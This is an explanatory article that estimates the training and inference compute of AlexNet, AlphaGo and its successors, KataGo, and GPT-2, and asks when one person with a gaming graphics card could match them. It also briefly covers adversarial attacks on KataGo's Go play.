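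Training reverses the comparison. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, so the 14-billion-parameter version took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the reference card about 600 years. Watson's developers ran more than 5,500 experiments averaging 2,000 processor-hours each. A 16-core computer with the same core speed would need about 78 years to run them all, but only five days to run an average one.

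An individual with IBM's programs and text could therefore have repeated one of those experiments at home, but couldn't have run Watson fast enough to compete. Qwen2.5-14B lets an individual answer clues in about a second, although an individual couldn't have trained the model.

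## AlexNet, 2012

AlexNet is a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues at the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet contest with it, after training it on two gaming graphics cards. Individuals could therefore train and run it at the same speed on their own hardware as soon as it appeared. The labelled photographs and the software were harder to get than the hardware.

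Programs entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and it made an error if none was right. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports an error rate of 15.3 per cent for AlexNet, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The 2010 and 2011 winners had used an older method, support vector machines, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result.

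The 15.3 per cent error rate comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a much larger set of images. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, which would still have won easily, and averaging five similar networks gave 16.4 per cent.

AlexNet's design is close to that of the 1989 zip code reader. Its early layers are "convolutional", meaning each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image and the network applies the same parameters at every position. But AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, while a network LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000. AlexNet also used dropout and the simpler neurons (ReLU) that Karpathy later added to the 1989 network. In a test on a smaller network, ReLU cut the number of passes through the training data needed to reach a given error by a factor of about six. Dropout roughly doubled the training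 time.

### How 3 GB of memory shaped the design

The Toronto team used a version of the GTX 580 with 3 GB of memory, twice the standard amount. AlexNet's parameters, at 32 bits each, took up only a quarter of a gigabyte. But training the network took more memory than one card had, partly because the cards processed 128 images at a time.

The team therefore put half the neurons on each card. Moving data between cards takes time, so the two halves exchanged results only at certain layers. In the second, fourth and fifth convolutional layers, a neuron received signals only from neurons on its own card. Connecting these layers across both cards would have raised the network's total from about 0.72 billion to 1.14 billion multiplications per image, so the split also reduced the computation by about a third.

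A network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer could train on one card, but its error rate was 1.2 percentage points higher. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the main limits on the network's size were the cards' memory and how long they were willing to train it. They expected faster cards and larger datasets alone to improve the results.

### Training compute by both methods

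As with the zip code reader, the count starts from the connections.

| Layers | Parameters | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Five convolutional layers | 2.3 million | 666 million |
| Three dense layers | 58.6 million | 59 million |
| Total | 61 million | 724 million |

The dense layers hold 96 per cent of the parameters but do only 8 per cent of the multiplications. With the additions (× 2) and the backward pass (× 3) included, about 90 passes through the images took:

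(724 × 10⁶) × 2 × 3 × (1.2 × 10⁶) × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The 6ND rule for dense networks would give only 3.9 × 10¹⁶, a twelfth of this.

Training took five to six days. Taking 5.5 days and assuming 33 per cent utilisation, the hardware method gives:

2 cards × (1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second) × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI published the same two results. Epoch AI's figure is also 4.7 × 10¹⁷, and *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses it as a baseline. These estimates aren't independent, because they count the same operations in the same design. The training time is a better check. If the count is right, the cards averaged 29 to 34 per cent of their peak speed, which is plausible for 2012.

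AlexNet took about 7 million times as much computation to train as the zip code reader. These totals are for one network. Training five, one after another, would have taken about four weeks on the two cards. An individual could therefore have reached an error rate of 16.4 per cent within a month, but probably not the full entry's 15.3 per cent.

Two of the cards and a PC to hold them would have cost perhaps $3,000 to $3,500 in today's money, which fits the budget for an individual's hardware.

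### The photographs and the code

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, led the team that built ImageNet. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes the process. The team took about 22,000 categories from a database of English words, searched the web for pictures of each, and had people check the results. Li and a graduate student calculated that hired undergraduates would need more than 18 years. The team instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and finished in two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images.

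No individual could have repeated that work at home. The contest used a smaller set of about 1.4 million images, including test images, because Li thought the full collection might be too large to distribute.

The second requirement was code that used a graphics card efficiently. A Core i7-950 desktop processor would have needed almost six months to train AlexNet, assuming it reached the same fraction of its peak speed as the cards did. Graphics cards were faster, but a straightforward CUDA program could still waste most of a card's speed. Krizhevsky wrote fast routines for convolutional layers and made them public, so other people with gaming cards could use them instead of writing their own.

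Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, show how much such code mattered. Their first program for a different kind of image network ran at 300 billion FLOP per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. Krizhevsky's earlier techniques didn't help, because a single filter in their largest networks could be too big for the card's fast on-chip memory. They changed the network slightly so that groups of neurons took input from the same patch of the image. This turned the work into multiplying dense matrices, which graphics cards do well, and the main routines ran at 700 to 885 billion FLOP per second on a GTX 680.

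Most of this programming is no longer necessary. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) estimates that work that took several months in 2012 can now be done in a dozen lines of code.

### Google's 16,000 processor cores

Google was training a larger image network on ordinary processors at about the same time. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a network with a billion parameters, trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores in total. The network learned from 10 million unlabeled YouTube frames by compressing and reconstructing each one, which forced it to find patterns that many images shared.

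One of its neurons came to respond to faces and distinguished images with faces from others with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no face". Another neuron responded to cats.

If each core peaked at about 20 billion FLOP per second, the cluster's theoretical peak speed was about 100 times that of the Toronto team's two cards. Yet the network trained on the cluster was worse at naming objects. After further training with labels, it named the right category for 19.2 per cent of images in a version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories. AlexNet with one extra layer, trained on the same dataset, got 32.6 per cent right. The two teams split the images differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

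The comparison is a little unfair to Google, whose network was built mainly to test what could be learned without labels. It also used separate parameters for each position in the image, while AlexNet reused the same ones across positions. Much of Google's extra hardware went into a design that proved less effective for this task.

Coates and colleagues trained a network of the same type and size in a couple of days on three machines, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards. The twelve cards replaced 16,000 processor cores, or more than a thousand cores per card. The Register (2013) reports that a version with 1.8 billion parameters scored 88 per cent at best in recognising objects such as faces.

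The main difficulty was communication between machines. A card could compute the corrections for 250 million parameters in milliseconds per image, but sending them to another machine over an ordinary network cable took at least eight seconds. Coates and colleagues used InfiniBand, a much faster connection found in supercomputers, and divided each image among the cards to reduce the data they exchanged. With 16 machines, they could train networks of more than 11 billion parameters.

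Individuals couldn't yet afford this hardware. The 12 cards cost about $6,000 at their launch price, not counting the servers and the InfiniBand equipment. But running all 12 at 800 billion FLOP per second for two full days would take at most 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the reference card could do in under six hours.

### Training AlexNet on the reference card

At 40 per cent utilisation, the reference card could train AlexNet in about an hour and a half:

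(4.7 × 10¹⁷) ÷ (8.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second) ≈ 5,600 seconds, or 93 minutes

In practice, training would probably take longer. To make 90 passes through 1.2 million images in 93 minutes, the computer would have to load, decompress and crop more than 19,000 images per second, which an ordinary desktop processor would struggle to do.

As a rough check, researchers at MIT trained ResNet-18, a more accurate network than AlexNet, in 35 minutes on one A100 in 2022. They used FFCV, their program for loading images quickly, and made 16 passes through the same contest images. With full-size images, the run would have required about 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and doing that in 35 minutes would use 32 per cent of the A100's peak speed. They used smaller images for most of the training, so the real utilisation was lower. At 20 to 30 per cent utilisation, the reference card would train AlexNet in two to three hours.

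### Reaching the same accuracy with less computation

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to train to the same accuracy. Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet themselves and set the target at its final accuracy, which was 79.1 per cent with five guesses per image. They then trained newer networks on the same images, mostly with public code, and counted how many passes through the images each needed to reach the target. They calculated each network's total computation from the number of passes and the operations per image.

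| Network | Year | Passes needed | Multiplications per image | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 billion | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 billion | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 billion | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 billion | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 billion | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 billion | 44 times |

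This is equivalent to halving the required computation every 16 months. GoogLeNet used more computation per image than AlexNet but needed far fewer passes through the training images, while ShuffleNet reduced computation mainly by leaving out most of the connections between neurons. Some newer networks did not reduce the computation required. VGG-11, from 2014, is more accurate than AlexNet when fully trained but took 38 per cent more computation to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

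Training the newer network took 44 times less computation than AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The Toronto team's two cards would have finished in about three hours if they had run it as efficiently as they ran AlexNet. The reference card could do the arithmetic in about two minutes, though loading the images would take much longer. Once trained, a version of ShuffleNet also matched AlexNet's accuracy with 18 times less computation per image.

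The factor depends on some debatable choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8 per cent after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. They also changed the schedule that sets the size of the corrections during training for every network except AlexNet, which often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. Their figures leave out the computation used to find EfficientNet's design, which came partly from an automated search.

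Other choices may make the 44-fold figure too low. The newer networks were designed for much higher accuracy, so tuning them for AlexNet's level could have reduced their computation further. Hernandez and Brown also point out that their measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over the methods of 2011, which might have needed an enormous amount of computation to reach the same accuracy.

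Erdil and Besiroglu estimated progress differently, by fitting a formula to published results for image networks. In the formula, accuracy depends on training compute, the number of training images and the year. They found that better methods halved the computation needed every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, a nine-month halving time would mean a gain of about 650-fold. A 25-month halving time would mean about 10-fold, and a 4-month halving time more than a million-fold, so their result is compatible with Hernandez and Brown's but much less precise.

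They argue that the choice of target explains part of the difference. An early network can reach an easy target if given more computation, so newer methods seem to add little. If the target is hard, the early network might never reach it, and nearly all the progress is then attributed to newer methods. Their formula gives a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60 per cent accuracy on the first guess, about AlexNet's level, and less than one month for 88 per cent.

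Hernandez and Brown had the same worry and tried a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015. The halving time was 17 months, almost the same as before. That result comes from only one pair of networks, but it is based on actual training runs. The very short halving time at 88 per cent comes from a formula at the edge of its data, where Erdil and Besiroglu warn against relying on it.

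They also estimated how much of the improvement came from better methods. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, better methods accounted for 65 per cent and more computation for 35 per cent. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger network from 2022, better methods accounted for 42 per cent, more computation for 44 per cent and more training images for 15 per cent.

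## AlphaGo and its successors, 2016 to the present

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international Go titles, 4 games to 1. Two years later, anyone with a good gaming graphics card could download and run a program that played above human level. Training such a program at home is still impractical. The reference card would need about ten months to repeat the original training run of KataGo, an unusually efficient successor, and about 120 years to repeat DeepMind's largest run for AlphaGo Zero.

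### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. Deep Blue's kind of search also needs a quick way to score positions, and nobody had found a good one for Go.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to score positions. The first, called the policy network, gave every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 28 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, and it predicted the player's move 57 per cent of the time.

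The value network estimated who would win from a given position. Training it on the same human games worked badly, because positions from one game are nearly alike and share a result, so the network memorised the games. DeepMind instead had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each.

AlphaGo combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search. Each "simulation" started at the current position and followed the moves with the highest score:

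score = average result so far + bonus

The bonus was proportional to the policy network's probability for the move, divided by one plus the number of earlier visits. AlphaGo therefore tried likely moves first, then spent more time on those that had turned out well. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it with both the value network and a rollout, here a single very fast game. It used the average of the two scores to update the results for every move leading to that position. After thousands of simulations, it played the move it had visited most.

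In its match against the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. On one machine, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,177 when it scored positions with its value network alone, 2,416 with rollouts alone and 2,890 with both.

### What AlphaGo Zero changed

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without the human games that AlphaGo had learned from. Like TD-Gammon, it started with random parameters and learned by playing itself. It used one network to produce both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner, and it didn't use rollouts.

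AlphaGo Zero also searched during training. For every move of every practice game, it ran 1,600 simulations, which usually found better moves than the network suggested on its own. The training program then adjusted the network to reduce this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the game's result (+1 or −1) and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move, π is the share of the search's visits that went to it, and p is the probability the network gave it. The full formula also has a small penalty for large parameters. The network learned to give higher probability to the moves that the search visited most, which made the next search stronger.

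After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version 100–0. For comparison, DeepMind trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. A second AlphaGo Zero run lasted 40 days and used a network twice as deep.

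| Version | Hardware for playing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015, one machine | 48 CPUs and 8 graphics chips | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, 2015, distributed (beat Fan Hui) | 1,202 CPUs and 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 (beat Lee Sedol) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | not stated | 3,055 |

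TPUs are Google's own AI chips. The ratings use a scale that puts Fan Hui at 2,908. They come from games between programs at about five seconds per move, so they may exaggerate the gaps. Playing strength rose greatly while the hardware shrank, which fits Thompson and colleagues' finding that computing power explains only about half the variation in strength among Go programs. Later in 2017, AlphaZero applied the same method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

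### AlphaGo Zero's training compute

The larger AlphaGo Zero network had 40 blocks, each with two convolutional layers of 256 filters. Each filter covers a 3-by-3 patch at each of the board's 361 points:

40 × 2 × (3 × 3 × 256 × 256) × 361 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰ multiplications

With the additions, evaluating one position takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The 40-day run generated 29 million games. If an average game lasted 200 moves, self-play took:

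(29 × 10⁶ games) × 200 moves × 1,600 simulations × (3.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

An average of 150 moves per game would reduce this estimate to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The three-day run used a network with half as many blocks and played 4.9 million games, so it took about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, a twelfth of the original estimate.

The time per move gives a rough check. The three-day run involved about a billion moves at 0.4 seconds each. A single machine would have needed more than 12 years to play them, so about 1,500 machines must have worked in parallel. With four TPUs each, that would be 6,000 chips, close to the 5,000 DeepMind later used for AlphaZero.

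Published estimates differ mainly because of what they count. Epoch AI once listed AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 500 times lower than the figure above. This is almost exactly the cost of adjusting the network without playing the games:

(3.1 × 10⁶ batches) × 2,048 positions × 3 × (3.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Elsewhere, Epoch AI names AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a count that must include self-play. OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than half the estimate derived here, but OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three. About 10²³ FLOP is a safe order-of-magnitude estimate for AlphaGo Zero's training compute.

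Estimates based on chips and time can also be wrong when it is unclear what counts as one chip. A forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), gave an estimate of 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. A reader pointed out that the calculation mixed up single TPUs with boards that hold several, and that the right figure was 6 × 10²² FLOP.

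### The public replications

DeepMind didn't publish AlphaGo Zero's parameters, so other programmers had to repeat the training. Leela Zero, started by the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, relied on volunteers' graphics cards. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo in its own data centre. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that ELF reached superhuman level after two weeks on 2,000 graphics chips and beat professional players. The Chinese company Tencent also released a program with a trained network, PhoenixGo, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

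KataGo needed far less hardware. It trained for 19 days on an average of 26 to 27 V100s, NVIDIA data-centre chips from 2017, starting from random play and finishing stronger than ELF (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*).

| Program | Hardware for training | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs | several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100s | 13 to 14 days | 74 GPU-years |
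| Leela Zero | volunteers' graphics cards | several years | at least 10 times KataGo's computation |
| KataGo, original run | about 27 V100s | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

### How KataGo saved so much computation

ELF used 74 GPU-years to KataGo's 1.4, a factor of 53. Some of that difference could reflect better-written software, so Wu also compared how many positions each program's network evaluated in self-play, weighted by network size. He had to estimate ELF's count from the length of its games, its 1,600 simulations per move and a 20 per cent allowance for repeated positions.

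To compare strength, he ran about 21,000 games among versions of KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF, with the same number of search steps per move. KataGo reached ELF's rating with about a fiftieth of the computation. It won 60 to 64 per cent of the games in three 400-game matches against ELF, with both programs on one V100.

Wu then removed KataGo's improvements one at a time and trained each reduced version for about two days. The last column shows how much longer training took without each improvement.

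| Improvement | How it helps | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Quick searches on three quarters of turns | Finishes more games, so the network sees more results | 1.37 |
| Forced trials of unlikely moves | Finds surprising good moves, then removes the failed trials from the training data | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | Gives each part of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | Gives the network more to learn from each position | 1.30 |
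| Predicting the score and the owner of each point | Shows which part of the board the network misjudged | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Supplies facts such as which stones are easy to capture | 1.55 |

Predicting ownership made the largest difference. A lost game shows only that something went wrong over some 200 moves. If the network predicted that it would own the lower left corner and then lost it, the correction can focus on that corner. The last two improvements depend on the rules of Go and together cut the computation by a factor of 2.6, while the four general ones cut it by a factor of 3.6.

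The six factors multiply to 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low because several of the improvements were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. He attributes some of the rest to differences in software and hardware set-up. KataGo also began with a small network that needed about 4 per cent as much computation per position as its final one, and didn't switch to full size until day 7.5. The tests didn't measure that saving separately.

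The same improvements may help less in other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which used KataGo as its closest model, says that chess may need a different balance between finishing more games and searching more positions.

### When one card could play above human level

Whether an individual can match the speed of these systems depends on the version. The 48 TPUs that played Lee Sedol had a combined peak of about 4,400 trillion 8-bit operations per second, more than five times the reference card's 838 trillion. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network needed about 68 trillion useful FLOP per second to run 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds. An RTX 4090 at 40 per cent utilisation does about 66 trillion, so individuals could roughly match that speed in 2022.

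Individuals could run a system of equal ability several years earlier. Facebook published ELF's trained network in 2018. A search of 1,600 simulations with a network of that size takes about 2.7 × 10¹³ FLOP per move. The GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 gaming card from 2017, could do this computation in about seven seconds at a third of its peak speed. With the same amount of search, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after three days of training.

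Older cards might have been fast enough too. At 33 per cent utilisation, the GTX 580 of 2010 would take about 52 seconds for such a search. Lee Sedol's match allowed each side two hours, or about a minute per move in a game of 240 moves. The network's parameters occupy less than 0.1 GB, so they would fit in the card's memory. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the card might not reach 33 per cent utilisation when it evaluates only a few positions at a time. But the calculation suggests that home hardware was nearly capable of playing at AlphaGo's level six years before the match, although individuals lacked a trained network.

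### Whether one card could train such a program

The original AlphaGo is the easiest version to train, because its networks learned mostly from human games and played their practice games without search. DeepMind trained the version that beat Fan Hui on 50 GPUs for about a month. The policy network took 2.8 × 10⁹ FLOP per position, so the training steps and practice games that Silver and colleagues described in 2016 come to about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a four-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

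The estimate for KataGo has to start from chip time. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second, so 513 chip-days at 40 per cent utilisation come to 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Training run | Training compute | Time on the reference card |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 version | 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 11 days |
| KataGo, first two days | 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 32 days |
| KataGo, full original run | 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 10 months |
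| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 2.7 × 10²² FLOP | 10 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 120 years |

Only the 2015 AlphaGo passes the one-month test. An RTX 4090 could have trained it in about two weeks, so individuals could have matched its training by 2022. The same calculation can't be done for the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had larger networks and trained for several months.

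According to Wu, KataGo's two-day self-play runs reached about the strength of a human professional. They took only slightly more computation than the reference card can do in a month. Several people had already trained programs to strong amateur level in days on single graphics cards. With Wu's 2019 method, the reference card would probably need one to ten months to match the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Better methods may have shortened that since. The cheaper RTX 5080 would take nearly twice as long as the reference card.

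An individual could rent enough computing power to repeat KataGo's original training run. At the 2022 price of $2.23 per hour for an H100, this would cost about $3,400, compared with about $500,000 for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.

### Volunteers pooling their cards

Self-play is unusually easy to divide among home computers. Each game is independent, so a volunteer's computer can download the latest network, play games for hours and send back short records of the moves. This doesn't require the fast connections that Coates and colleagues needed to split one image network among many graphics cards. The central computer only has to adjust the network, which takes a tiny share of the computation.

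Ten reference cards running constantly could repeat KataGo's original run in a month, and about 1,500 could repeat AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. Leela Zero's volunteers needed much longer because their cards were slower and the software had bugs during the first 10 to 15 per cent of the run. Its later networks were nevertheless much stronger than ELF's by 2019. The project also used some games generated with ELF's networks, so the volunteers didn't do all of the work.

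Pooling computers does not meet the criterion of one person with one computer, but it let private individuals train a superhuman program years before any of them could do so alone. KataGo later adopted the same approach. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's latest networks by then had taken more than 15,000 V100-days to train. One reference card would need about 24 years to do the same training.

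### Weaknesses that ratings don't show

In that paper, a program trained specifically to beat KataGo won more than 97 per cent of its games against it. The program is not good at Go, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs beat it easily. It wins mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until it is too late to save it.

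In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used the trick without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. A program that is far stronger than any professional in ordinary games can still lose to an amateur who knows its weakness. The dates above apply to ordinary play.

KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this made the attack harder but didn't stop it. A newly trained attacker won 65 per cent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network. The developer then added examples of that attack too, but another attacker won 56 per cent against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, about 40 times as many as AlphaGo Zero did in training.

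## GPT-2, 2019: a language model retrained by individuals

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it in full that November. By the usual estimate, training the largest version took a week on Google's TPUs and cost about $43,000. In March 2026, a model with a slightly higher average test score took less than two hours to train on eight rented H100s, for about $40. The reference card could do the same arithmetic in about four days. But a long training run on an actual gaming card, using a similar amount of computation, produced a much weaker model.

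### Predicting the next word

GPT-2 writes text one token at a time. Given the start of a text, the network assigns each of about 50,000 possible tokens a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that came next in the training text more probable. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains the correct next token.

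Researchers usually measure success by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27. Validation loss is the loss on text that wasn't used in training.

OpenAI trained four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. It held back the larger ones at first, citing possible misuse, and published the largest in November 2019. At 16 bits per parameter, that version takes up 3 GB, so it fits easily in the memory of a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017. Individuals could therefore run GPT-2 on their own hardware as soon as OpenAI released it.

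### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

OpenAI described the network's design and the training text, 40 GB from about 8 million web pages. It didn't disclose the training time, the cost or the number of passes through the text. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, reconstructed the cost from a Reddit thread and a model card:

32 × 168 hours × $8 per hour ≈ $43,000

He describes the hardware as 32 TPU v3 chips, but Google charged $8 per hour for a board with four chips. Hugging Face's model card for the smallest GPT-2 says OpenAI used 256 TPU cores for the largest, which would be 128 chips on 32 boards. The 32 therefore probably refers to boards. Each chip has a peak speed of about 123 trillion FLOP per second, so at an assumed 40 per cent utilisation:

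128 chips × 604,800 seconds × (1.23 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

If OpenAI used only 32 chips, the total falls to 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the cost to about $10,800. One pass through roughly 10 billion tokens would take 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the higher total implies about 42 passes and the lower about 11. We can't determine which total is right by counting operations, because either number of passes is possible.

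The reference card would need 17 months for the larger total and about four months for the smaller. Together, 128 of these TPUs have 75 times the card's peak speed.

### The falling cost of equalling GPT-2

In 2024, Karpathy published llm.c, a compact training program written in C and CUDA. He used it to train models of GPT-2's smallest and largest sizes. He trained the smaller model on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and it reached a validation loss of 3.28 after 45 minutes on eight H100s.

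That result became the starting point for a public speed contest. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) requires contestants to reach the same loss on eight H100s without changing the text, and to show through repeated runs that the result isn't luck. The record fell to about 3 minutes by January 2025, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a further fall to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the best time was about 86 seconds. In June, Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds, the latest record found.

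Karpathy's nanochat, released in October 2025, covers every step from preparing text to chatting with the finished model. Its target is GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, an average over 22 tests on which random guessing scores about zero. When nanochat was released, passing GPT-2 took about 12 hours on eight H100s, which cost $24 per hour to rent, according to Willison's *nanochat* (2025). By January 2026 it took 3.04 hours. Two software sites, RepoPilot and Apidog, list a record of 1.65 hours, which RepoPilot dates to 14 March 2026.

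The table prices all the H100 runs at $24 per hour. For the original, it assumes 32 boards.

| Run | Model size | Target | Chips and time | Price | Reference card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 1.5 billion | none | 128 TPU v3s, 168 hours | $43,000 | 17 months |
| llm.c, 2024 | 124 million | loss of 3.28 | 8 H100s, 45 minutes | $18 | 1 day |
| llm.c, 2024 | 1.5 billion | GPT-2's HellaSwag score | 8 H100s, 24 hours | $576 | 38 days |
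| modded-nanogpt, October 2024 | 1.5 billion | GPT-2's HellaSwag score | 8 H100s, 9.7 hours | $233 | 15 days |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 24 layers | CORE of 0.2565 | 8 H100s, 3.04 hours | $73 | 6 days |
| nanochat, March 2026 | about 24 layers | CORE of 0.2565 | 8 H100s, 1.65 hours | $40 | about 4 days |
| modded-nanogpt, June 2026 | 124 million | loss of 3.28 | 8 H100s, 77 seconds | $0.52 | about 50 minutes |

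HellaSwag is a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. The nanochat model of January 2026 had about 730 million parameters in its main layers, half as many as the largest GPT-2, plus large look-up tables that add almost no arithmetic. It was trained on about 8.8 billion tokens.

The January figure for the reference card is the most reliable, because nanochat's *Leaderboard* reports an operation count of 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The last two are rougher, because recent records use some 8-bit arithmetic and code written for the H100, and a gaming card would probably run them less efficiently.

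On these figures, the first recipe to pass the one-month test was the modded-nanogpt run of October 2024. An RTX 4090 could have done its arithmetic in about 19 days. But a standard set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter during training, so 1.5 billion parameters would fill the card's 24 GB and leave no room for intermediate results. The owner would have needed memory-saving changes, which usually slow training down.

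### Chips, software, data and methods

Karpathy attributes the fall in cost, from $43,000 to $73, to better chips, software, methods and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Comparing peak speeds, rental prices and operation counts partly separates their contributions.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Newer chips and cheaper rental | 5.4 | peak FLOP per dollar, TPU v3 to H100 |
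| Higher utilisation | 1.25 | 40 per cent (assumed) to 50 per cent |
| Fewer operations | 88 | 3.8 × 10²¹ to 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Total | about 590 | $43,000 to $73 |

The first factor is fairly reliable, but the other two depend on the utilisation assumed for 2019. If OpenAI's chips achieved only 20 per cent utilisation, software would account for a factor of 2.5 and the reduction in operations for a factor of 44. If OpenAI used 32 chips instead of 128, the total saving would fall to about 150-fold and the reduction in operations to 22-fold.

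Two outside analyses that METR cites also give different totals. One estimates a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware since 2019, and the other a 75-fold reduction in cost. But both found that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 each year, or 27 to 41 over seven years, which is within the range above.

The effects of data and methods are harder to separate. The large llm.c run took about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, about a fourteenth of the higher estimate for the original, although Karpathy kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged. Better text may explain much of that reduction, but OpenAI may also have trained GPT-2 for longer than it needed to reach its score. The January nanochat run used a sixth as many operations as the llm.c run. Changes to the network and the training procedure probably account for most of this further reduction, though the two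 runs aimed at different scores.
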